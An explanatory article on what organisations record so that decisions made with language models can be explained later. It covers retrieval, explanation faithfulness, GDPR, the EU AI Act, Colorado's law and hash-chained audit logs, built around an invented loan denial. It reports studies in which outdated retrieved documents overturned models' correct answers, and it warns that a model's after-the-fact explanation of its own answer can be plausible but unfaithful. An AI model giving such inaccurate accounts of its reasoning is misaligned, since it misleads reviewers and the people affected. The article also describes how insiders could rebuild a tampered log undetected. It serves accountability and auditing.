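# What to record so that a language model's decision can be explained later: credit, medicine and criminal justice

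## What it takes to explain a decision made with a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from large collections of writing. Lenders, hospitals, police forces and courts use these models to help make decisions about individuals. For example, a model may read a loan file and recommend denial, or draft a follow-up plan after a patient's visit. The person affected, a regulator, a judge or the organisation's own auditors may ask why a decision was made, often months later, when staff no longer remember the case and engineers have changed the software. How much they can find out depends largely on the decision record, which is everything the organisation stored about that decision: the inputs, the settings, the output and what staff did with the output.

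### How the decision comes about

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and all the material for a case has to fit inside it.

The prompt is the text that the organisation's software sends to the model. The software assembles it for each case from several sources. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which stay the same for every applicant, such as an instruction to assess the file against the lending policy and recommend approval or denial. The software adds the person's own data, such as an application form or a set of laboratory results. It may also add retrieved context, which consists of passages that a search step selects from a collection of documents.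 A bank needs this step because its internal manuals were probably never in the model's training data, and because policies change after training ends. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and *VersionRAG* (2025), a paper on documents that change over time, describes it as the dominant way to ground a model's answers in outside sources.

Search steps of this kind commonly rank passages by how close their meaning is to the question, which doesn't take into account which version of a document is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions get nearly the same similarity score, so the search cannot distinguish them without added date information.

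Once the prompt is complete, the model generates its output one token at a time. In *Heads or Tails* (2025), a language model consists of a probability distribution over the next token and a sampling function that picks one. With x for the prompt, t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens generated so far, and rₖ for a random number between 0 and 1, step k looks like this:

tₖ = Sample( P( · | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁ ), rₖ )

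Each token the model generates depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model also uses a random number to choose each token, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats the prompt as the model's only input. For a given model and settings, then, a document can influence the answer only if its text is in the prompt. A manual in a bank's files that was never included in the prompt had no effect on the output, even if the bank was required to follow it.

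Many current models generate a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which they work through the case in ordinary language before they answer. The trace consists of tokens like any other output, and the answer that follows depends on it. But the trace may not correctly describe what produced the answer, and researchers have had to test whether it does by experiment.

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that most so-called decision tools only produce a recommendation, which a person then follows or ignores. An explanation of the decision should also cover what that person did. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts that begins before the decision and continues after it, and argues that explanations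 of the model alone often give a regulator too little information about that process. For example, a hospital reviewing missed follow-ups, a scenario from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), would want to know how often clinicians accepted the model's draft with almost no edits.

### An invented loan application

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for a loan of $18,000. The applicant earns $4,200 a month and pays $1,848 a month on existing debts, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 44%. The bank's current policy manual sets the limit at 45%. The edition it replaced set the limit at 43% and is still in the collection that the search step draws on. The search step retrieves the old manual but not the current one. It also retrieves a bank statement that shows three overdrafts.

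The model receives 20,000 input tokens, or about 15,000 words. It generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer that recommends denial. A loan officer confirms the recommendation.

So the applicant failed an outdated test by one percentage point and would have passed the current one by the same margin. The decision is harder to explain because the overdrafts might have led to a denial anyway.

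The error is realistic. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. They took only the questions that a model answered correctly without any document, then supplied a genuine but outdated one. The old document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even though nothing in the prompt told the models to rely on it. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A bank's setup is probably closer to this second condition, because a lender's standing instructions would normally tell the model to apply the policy it is given. Stronger models were also affected. Supplying one outdated document reversed 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had right.

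Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help, using 50 cases in which they kept the old document fixed and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The models adjusted their answers only a little. When the prompt included the date the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases. A publication date on the cover of the old manual might therefore not have helped the applicant. None of these cases concerned lending, so the percentages don't apply to banks, but the mechanism would be the same.

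### Justification, history and causal account

If the applicant asks why the bank said no, the bank could give three different kinds of answer, each needing different evidence.

A justification shows that the decision fits the rules. It needs the rule in force on the day of the decision, verified facts about the applicant, the step that applies the rule to those facts, and proof that whoever decided had the authority to. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a lender who cites a 45% ceiling on debt-to-income ratios and explains that the ceiling protects borrowers from taking on too much debt. In the invented case, the applicant's ratio of 44% is under that ceiling, so it cannot justify the denial. The overdrafts might justify it, if the current manual treats them as grounds for denial.

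Justifying a decision doesn't require knowing how the model reached its answer. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, count this as an advantage. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right, and they hold that a reliable system can deserve trust on normative reasons alone. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without a full account of how it works, and an appeals judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without looking for the true motives. This is a good argument about whether a bank should use a system. It helps much less when one applicant suspects a mistake, because the bank can later construct a respectable justification from reasons that played no part in the decision. A reviewer who noticed the overdrafts could write a convincing letter about them and never discover the old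 manual.

American judges review a public agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and they distrust reasons offered later (Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). A private lender is in a different legal position, but the reason for the distrust applies there too. Brandes also observes that organisations tend to keep the inputs and the outcome but lose the step between them, where someone applied a particular rule to particular material. Even a legal duty to state reasons may not preserve that step. European law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, yet 18 of the 25 such statements that Brandes sampled had no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding.

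A history is a record of what the system received and did, in order. Tajouri and colleagues use the word "explanation" only for something close to this, an account of what actually happened in the process. A history has to be built from records made at the time of the decision: the exact text of the prompt, including the retrieved passages, the version of the model and its settings, the output, and the officer's action. It would expose the bank's error at once, because anyone reading the prompt would find a 43% limit in it, but it would not prove that the limit affected the decision. Ojewale and colleagues, who design logs for this purpose, concede that their audit trails establish the order of events but do not show that one event caused another.

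A causal account identifies the factors that changed the outcome. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) distinguishes general causation, the factors that bring about a kind of outcome, from actual causation, the facts that brought about one particular outcome. An applicant who asks about a decision is asking about actual causation. The intuitive test is whether the outcome would have been different without the fact in question. To apply it, someone has to run the same model again on the stored inputs with one thing changed and compare the results. This has to be done repeatedly because the output varies by chance.

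In the invented case, the old limit alone may have caused the denial, or the overdrafts alone, or the denial may have required both. Each may also have been enough by itself. A tester who then changed only one factor, by swapping in the current manual or removing the overdrafts, would still get a denial and might wrongly conclude that the factor had made no difference. According to *Searching for Actual Causes*, no practical method yet identifies actual causes, in the strict formal sense, for models that involve chance. Re-running the model also cannot show whether the loan officer would have confirmed an approval as readily as a denial.

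Lenders that use conventional scoring models have found it easier to explain their decisions, at least in principle. In a worked example from Tajouri and colleagues, a risk score of 0.8 is the sum of a baseline of 0.4, plus 0.3 for two recent defaults, plus 0.2 for low income, minus 0.1 for a stable job. Babic and colleagues object that when the scoring model is opaque, such figures come from a simpler model fitted afterwards around one applicant, and amount to a rationalisation. Explaining a language model's decision this way is harder still, because a prompt of 20,000 tokens doesn't come with a short list of named factors to divide the score among.

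An applicant who accepts the denial and hopes to be approved next time needs to know which changes would alter the result. An applicant who thinks the bank got it wrong needs reasons why the bank should reverse its decision, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that this takes evidence beyond an explanation of the model. Here the most useful evidence would be the page of the current manual that contains the 45% figure.

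### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the factors that caused the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction for language software in general, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

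Language models can easily produce the worst case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their training rewards fluent, sensible text, so the explanations they give of their own answers are "plausible by default", as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) puts it. The paper also points to the danger for patients when a doctor accepts such an explanation without checking it. Suppose the loan officer asks the model a month later why it recommended denial. The reply is a later explanation, new text that the model generates in response to a new prompt. It might cite the three overdrafts, which are real and would worry a careful lender, so the officer would have little reason to doubt it. If the model had actually recommended denial because of the 43% limit, the explanation would be unfaithful, and the applicant would spend the next year avoiding overdrafts without addressing the reason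 for the denial.

That example also shows why checking an explanation against the file isn't enough. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers often confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning. A sentence about three overdrafts agrees with the bank statement, but that doesn't show that the overdrafts led the model to its decision. Faithfulness to the model's reasoning is much harder to check because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

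### What an ordinary log would keep

Software developers keep logs mainly to check whether a program is running properly. In the invented case, an ordinary application log would contain the time of the call, a status code showing that the call succeeded, and the answer recommending denial.

Now the applicant complains, and a reviewer at the bank opens the log. The reviewer finds a limit of 45% in the policy manual, recalculates the ratio and gets 44%, which is within the limit. The log doesn't show why the model recommended denial. The model may have misread the income, miscalculated the ratio or made up a limit. It may have correctly applied the limit in an old manual, or accepted the ratio and recommended denial because of the overdrafts. The log would show the same time, status and answer in every case. The status shows only that the call returned text, and even an answer that mentioned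 a 43% limit would not show whether the model took that figure from a document or made it up.

A more detailed log may still leave out the text that a model received and produced. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification still under development, lists what a log of a model call should contain. It requires or recommends recording the model's name, the token counts and the reason the model stopped generating, where available. The system prompt, input messages and output messages are opt-in, and the specification warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. A bank that followed the specification without turning on the opt-in fields would know, for example, that its model had received 20,000 tokens, but would have none of the text.

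The bank might also log the search step. OpenTelemetry's example for retrieved documents consists of identifiers and relevance scores, such as "doc_123" with a score of 0.95. But the document with that identifier may have changed since the decision. If the bank has replaced the old manual with the new one under the same identifier, a reviewer who looks it up will find the 45% edition and wrongly conclude that the model was given the right policy.

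Some of the missing facts may be recorded elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar bank scenario in which the relevant information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, deployment logs and email threads. A patient investigator might work out from these which model was running that week and which version of the standing instructions it had. But the passages that the search step selected for this applicant may be lost, because the software assembled them for a single call and discarded them when it ended, unless someone had arranged to store them.

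## Laws that require explanations and logs across sectors

Most laws on automated decisions require an organisation to act later, such as by explaining a refusal or having a person reconsider it, and leave the organisation to work out what records it will need. Few state plainly, for example, whether a bank must store the passages that its search step retrieves. The bank therefore has to decide what to record by considering what it may later have to explain. It can start with an explanation such as "we refused your loan because your debts exceeded our limit" and ask what someone would need to check that it is true. They would need the limit the model received, the applicant's debt ratio, and some evidence that comparing the two led to the refusal.

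### Access to the logic of a decision under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the organisation must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person access to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

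In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for the bank to argue that its decision wasn't "solely" automated because a loan officer confirmed the model's recommendation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score on an applicant whom a lender then refused. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have a duty to provide information that only the agency had.

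That ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle the case of a bank whose own officer reads a model's recommendation. The outcome there would probably also depend on how heavily the officer relied on the output. To show this, the bank would need records of what its officers did, such as how often they departed from the model's recommendation and what else they opened before deciding.

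In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. The EU Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach that result. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she would not be able to follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

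The phrase "actually applied" matters for record-keeping. A bank that sends the applicant its current lending policy has described the principles it meant to apply. It needs the stored prompt to find out that the model received a 43% limit. The Court's suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual test, which also requires stored inputs. But this test can miss an outdated limit, because it varies only the personal data. If the ratio alone caused the denial, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that a ratio of 42% would have led to approval, without mentioning that the limit came from an old manual.

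Companies often answer such requests by claiming a trade secret. Under the ruling, national law can't bar access in every case that involves a trade secret, and a company that claims one must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. So the company needs a record it can hand over to them, even if the applicant may never see all of it.

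### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers logs and explanations in separate articles, and the requirements in both depend on whether a system is "high-risk". Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness, triaging emergency patients, several kinds of police work and helping judges research facts and law. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI in products covered by those laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as a model does when it evaluates an applicant's finances.

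Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These are events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The provider is the organisation that supplies the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to decide about people. A bank that builds its own loan system on a general-purpose model is probably both.

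For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 12 lists the minimum that logs must contain: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. It contains no such list for credit, medicine or the courts. A regulator could argue that monitoring a loan model requires logging prompts and retrieved text, because nobody can spot an outdated manual from a status code. I think this is the stronger argument, but the article mentions neither prompts nor retrieved text, so a provider could argue that times, error codes and version numbers are enough.

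Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Both articles cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. This limit matters when a bank rents a model from an outside company. The bank's software assembles the prompt and can store it, but the bank may be unable to control what the outside company records or deletes.

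Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, so it includes emergency triage systems but not diagnostic systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR may govern many credit cases.

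Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear whether the law also postponed the right to an explanation in Article 86. The European Commission's original proposal postponed the parts of Chapter III that contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final law kept that scope, Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It would have little effect yet, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part.

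### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, combines rules on notices, records and human review. It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in lending, insurance, housing, employment, education, health care and essential government services. The Act covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the outcome. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), the implementing regulations clarify that an output may meet this test when the person making the decision reviews it. The loan officer's confirmation would therefore not take the bank outside the Act.

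A bank might avoid the Act by asking the model only for a summary. The Act exempts a tool used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Suppose the bank stops asking for a recommendation and asks for a one-page summary instead. The summary opens with the three overdrafts and notes that the ratio is above "the 43% limit". An officer reads it and refuses the loan. The model has influenced the decision about as much as before, but the bank can now argue that it only summarised. A second clause exempts summaries only where the system produces no recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the decision. The remark about the limit looks like such an inference. The bank might still rely on the first clause, and if it succeeded, it would have no obligations to the applicant under the Act and no duty to keep records.

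When the Colorado Act applies, the bank has 30 days after an adverse decision to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The bank must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. The Act doesn't explicitly require reasons. It also doesn't include policy documents among the items to be disclosed, so an applicant could receive every required item and still not learn which manual the model used. The bank can combine this disclosure with the notice that federal credit law already requires, as long as the combined notice includes everything Colorado requires.

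Deployers must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after the decision. The statute lists version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks as optional examples. These records describe the system over time, so a bank could keep a complete changelog and still be unable to reconstruct what the model read about a particular applicant.

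The applicant may also ask for corrections and for human review. The right to correction covers inaccurate personal data, which doesn't help here because the income, debts and overdrafts were all correct and the mistake was in the manual. The bank must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors used to generate the output. To meet this requirement, which appears in a definition, the bank must keep more records than the section on record-keeping requires. Because the model's own later explanation may be unfaithful, the reviewer needs the stored prompt and, ideally, the results of re-running it.

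### The rules and the lawsuit

The statute left the details to the state's attorney general, whose department filed draft rules on 11 August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome accurately and specifically. For example, a deployer could have named the applicant's credit score and length of employment, but could not have simply cited "internal standards or policies". A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the decision would not have complied, so losing the evidence for those reasons would itself have been a violation.

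The same draft entitled people to all the inputs "pertaining to that individual", which would include the bank statement but probably not the lending manual. It also listed what to record about each human review: the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times, the evidence available, the reviewer's access to the system's inputs and principal factors, the result, and a written justification. This list is far more precise than anything in the statute, but it covers only the review, not the original decision.

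A reviewer following one of the draft's examples would have missed the invented error in the loan case. In the example, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but need not examine the underlying evidence any further. In the loan case, the search step returned a document, the model applied it and no component failed, so a reviewer who looked only for malfunctions would confirm the denial. The draft did provide for a fuller review where the system may have lacked important information, but someone must first suspect that information was missing.

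The department published a revised draft on 6 October, and lawyers read it differently. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department removed the standalone duty to disclose principal reasons but left the phrase in several examples. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) still lists principal reasons among the required contents of a notice. The remaining examples may explain the difference, since they suggest a duty that the rule no longer states.

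The department adopted final rules in November, but it is unclear whether they keep the August clause on deployers who cannot explain a decision. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) covers the adoption and the remaining formal steps, and PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* notes that the rules set out when a company can decline human review. Neither mentions the clause, so a deployer needs to check the adopted wording. Dropping the clause would remove the most direct penalty for a missing record, but the statute would still require a deployer to describe the system's role and give reviewers the principal factors.

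Enforcement also depends on a federal lawsuit, *xAI v. Weiser*, in which Elon Musk's AI company is challenging the Act. According to Moore & Van Allen, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The Act still takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a bank that waits for the ruling to start storing prompts could have to answer for decisions whose prompts it never stored.

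Even without the lawsuit, enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company normally has 60 days to cure a violation that can be cured. A company cannot cure its failure to save a prompt months earlier. The department has said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that such a statement is not binding. Good records may matter sooner in discrimination cases, which people can bring under other laws. In those cases the Act divides fault between developer and deployer, and each will want evidence of whether the model or the documents supplied to it caused the problem.

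### Why the Colorado Act largely misses hospitals and police

Colorado's Act covers health care, but its main duties don't apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. This exempts most hospitals and clinics from those duties. Hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and more specific disclosures when software determines who gets financial assistance. Medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees are also exempt. A model that drafts a follow-up plan might be exempt too, as a drafting tool.

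The Act's covered fields don't include policing, prosecution or the courts. The Act defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado, and Mondaq reports that the department considers state and local governments to fall outside it but encourages them to comply voluntarily. Explanations in medicine and criminal justice therefore depend mainly on the rules of those sectors.

### When a lawful log cannot support a lawful explanation

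The table sets each duty beside the records that its text names and the material that someone would need to check the answer.

| Duty | Status | Records the text names | Material needed to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): explain the logic actually applied | In force | None | Full prompt, including retrieved policy text; results of re-runs with changed data |
| AI Act, Article 12: log events | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Relevant events; specific contents only for remote biometric identification | Exact input and output text, model version and settings |
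| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Start date unclear | None | The model's output and a record of what the officer did with it |
| Colorado: describe the decision and the system's role | From January 2027; enforcement on hold | Version identifiers and changelogs, as optional examples | The same, plus the policy in force that day |
| Colorado: human review | From January 2027; enforcement on hold | None in the statute | Original evidence, full prompt and tests of which factors mattered |

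A bank could keep every log that a narrow reading of Article 12 requires and still be unable to answer a request under Article 86. Article 86 also sets no deadline for the request. An applicant who writes in the eighth month may therefore have a right to an explanation after the bank has lawfully deleted the logs needed to give one, unless financial services law requires the bank to keep them longer.

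The opposite failure, a convincing but false letter about the three overdrafts, is harder to detect because it would appear to meet any duty to give reasons. A regulator would need the prompt to prove the letter false, but no law in the table mentions prompts.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions come closer to naming it. They also take effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a right to learn how the system processed a person's information, including the parameters and the specific output. But the regulations apply only where a business decides without human involvement. The bank could avoid them by showing that its officer knew how to interpret the recommendation, analysed it together with the other relevant information and had authority to reject it. That would require a record of what the officer looked at, not just a log entry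 showing one click on "confirm".

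## What to record when the decision is made

None of these laws mentions prompts, so a bank that wants to explain its decisions later has to write its own list of what to store. It should save most of the material as it makes each decision, because staff may not be able to recreate the prompt once the templates, documents and models have changed.

### The fields of the decision record

The most important field is the assembled prompt, exactly as the software sent it, because it shows what text the model received, including the 43% limit in the loan case. The software should save the prompt just before sending it to the provider, after any components that may trim or reorder it have run. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models as measuring instruments, the software wrote to a log before and after every call, saving the full request, the raw response,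 the times, the provider's metadata and the number of retries. If the bank saves the request before sending it, a crash can't erase the evidence that a call took place. If the software called the model three times and used the last answer, a reviewer will want to see the other two.

Most of a prompt comes from a template, the fixed wording with blanks for each applicant's data. Even when the record contains the full prompt, the template's version number helps the bank find out which other applicants were assessed under the same instructions. If version 12 told the model to treat any overdraft as grounds for denial, the bank can look up every decision that used version 12.

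The prompt shows that the old manual reached the model, but not how. To explain that, the bank needs to record the search query, the version of the index (the searchable copy of its document collection), and every passage the search returned, with its rank and score. It should also keep a few passages that ranked just too low to be included in the prompt. If the software takes the top eight passages and the current manual came ninth, the bank has a ranking problem, and its engineers need to adjust the search. If the current manual isn't on the list at all, the index version shows whether anyone had added it by that date. If no one had, the fault may lie with whoever publishes the bank's policies.

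Software also cuts passages when a prompt gets too long. The prompt doesn't show what was cut, so only a list of the cut passages would reveal it. If the software cut a recent payslip showing another applicant's pay rise, for example, the model would assess an outdated income even though the bank held the right figure.

The record should contain both the model name the bank requested and the one the provider returned. OpenTelemetry's examples are "gpt-4" for the requested model and "gpt-4-0613" for the one that responded. A reviewer needs the more specific name because a general name can refer to different versions over time. The returned name alone doesn't prove which model ran, so the bank has to trust the provider unless it has a way to check. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes one in which the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model. Auditors send queries as ordinary customers,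 then identify themselves and request proof that this model produced the answers.

The bank should record the model's settings, including the temperature, which controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens, and the seed, a number that makes repeated runs more likely to match. A reviewer needs both to re-run the decision, though the same settings may still give a different answer. The bank should also record why the model stopped generating text. If it reached the maximum length, the answer may have been cut off before an exception that would have helped the applicant.

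Some systems let the model use tools, which are programs that the software runs at the model's request. A loan model might use a calculator to divide $1,848 by $4,200, or look up the applicant's credit file. The record should contain what the model sent to each tool and what came back. Without it, a reviewer can't tell whether a wrong ratio came from the calculator or from the model, or what the credit file contained at the time, since the file may have changed.

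When the software calls the model several times, the output of one call often becomes part of the next prompt, so each call needs its own record. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 10-step process in which step 7 produces a strange result and the developers can't easily determine what that step received. The paper proposes a language for writing such processes so that each step can access only the inputs it declares. A bank can save each prompt without a new language, but the saved prompts will be easier to review if each step receives only what it needs.

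Filters are programs that block or mask text on its way into or out of the model. A filter meant to hide account numbers might also hide a salary, so the bank should record which rule fired and the text before and after filtering. It should also record which checks ran without finding anything, because an instruction in the prompt doesn't prove that any software enforced it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that 84 to 96% of the security rules in instruction files had no control enforcing them.

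The raw output is the text as it arrived from the provider. Banking software may reduce a 500-token answer to a single word, such as "deny", and lose a condition like "unless the exception for existing customers applies". The raw output lets a reviewer check whether the software read the answer correctly. The bank should also keep any reasoning trace the provider returns, although providers differ in how much of it they release.

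The last group of fields covers the loan officer. The bank should store what the officer saw on screen, which documents they opened, what they changed, what they approved, and the time of each action. An officer who saw only the word "deny" and a line about overdrafts had no chance to notice the 43% limit. The times help show how carefully the officer looked. Four seconds between opening the file and clicking "confirm" would be strong evidence that nobody reviewed it. Ten minutes would be much weaker evidence that someone did, since the officer may have been on the phone.

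### Snapshots and pointers

A snapshot is a stored copy of the exact text the model received. A pointer is a stored reference to a document, such as a file name, and the document may later change or disappear. Pointers take up almost no space and don't create another copy of sensitive text, so engineers have good reasons to prefer them.

In the loan case, a pointer would lead the reviewer to the wrong conclusion. The record contains the entry "retrieved context: the lending policy". When the applicant complains eight months later, the reviewer opens the lending policy and finds the current 45% limit. The reviewer concludes that the model misread the figures, apologises for a one-off mistake and approves the loan. But the old manual is still in the index, so the bank keeps denying loans to people with ratios between 43% and 45%. With a snapshot, the reviewer would have read "43%" in the stored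 passage and looked for its source.

A more precise pointer, such as "lending policy, sixth edition, page 12", would work if the bank kept every edition unchanged. The bank could also add a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. If the hash of the manual that the pointer opens didn't match the hash in the record, the reviewer would know that the manual had changed. But nobody can recover the text from its hash, so the 43% would still be missing.

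The bank can get the benefits of a snapshot without storing the manual again for every applicant. It saves each distinct passage once, labeled with its hash, in storage that nobody can overwrite. Each decision record then lists the hashes of the passages used in that decision.

A snapshot does not show whether the policy edition it contains was in force that day. A reviewer who reads only the stored prompt finds a limit of 43% and a ratio of 44%, and may conclude that the bank was right to deny the loan. So that reviewers can discover the error, the bank also needs a history of its policies, separate from the index, with the text of each edition and the dates on which it applied.

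### How a tamper-evident log works

An applicant who sues the bank may suspect that someone edited the record after the complaint. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. Ojewale and colleagues link entries this way in their audit-trail software, using a standard hash function called SHA-256.

The software takes the content of the first entry, adds a fixed starting word, "GENESIS", and calculates a hash of the two together. It stores that hash with the entry. For the second entry, it combines the new content with the first entry's hash and calculates a hash of both. It continues in the same way for every later entry. With eₖ for the content of entry k and H for the hash function, the rule is:

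h₁ = H(GENESIS, e₁)

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

The table below shows three entries from the loan case. Its hashes are short, invented ones because real SHA-256 hashes are usually written as 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt sent, with a limit of 43% | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Model recommends denial | 7c1e | b930 |
| 3 | Loan officer confirms denial | b930 | 4af2 |

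Suppose someone at the bank changes "43%" to "45%" in entry 1. An auditor runs a program that recalculates every hash. The altered text gives e05d, but the hash recorded in entry 1 is still 7c1e, so the program reports a mismatch. The editor could replace 7c1e with e05d, but then entry 2 would have the wrong previous hash. Correcting that would change entry 2's own hash and break the link to entry 3. If the editor deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 refers to a hash, b930, that is no longer in the log.

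*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which actions AI agents may take, also numbers its entries, so its verifier can report whether it found a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous hash or altered content. The system computes each entry's hash from fingerprints of the sensitive text and stores the text itself in a separate encrypted column, so an operator can erase the text later without breaking the chain.

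The protection takes very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that a hash-chained log recorded about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds, although this was 93 times slower than a plain list in the computer's memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a median delay of about 48 microseconds for another such log, with 512 bytes of storage per entry. A model call usually takes at least tens of milliseconds, so a loan officer wouldn't notice the added delay. The 512 bytes don't include a 15,000-word prompt, which the bank would have to store as well.

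A valid chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a programming error caused the software to log the template instead of the finished prompt, the chain would preserve the wrong text. It also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap. If an officer phoned a manager about the application before denying it and nobody logged the call, the chain would still be valid.

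Someone at the bank with full access to the log could also change entry 1 and recalculate every later hash, and the rebuilt chain would pass the auditor's check. At the speed that *AuditWeave* measured, rebuilding a log of a million entries would take less than half a minute. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the bank deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that checking the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but to detect this kind of truncation, the auditor would also need to know how many entries the log had before the deletion or what its latest hash was.

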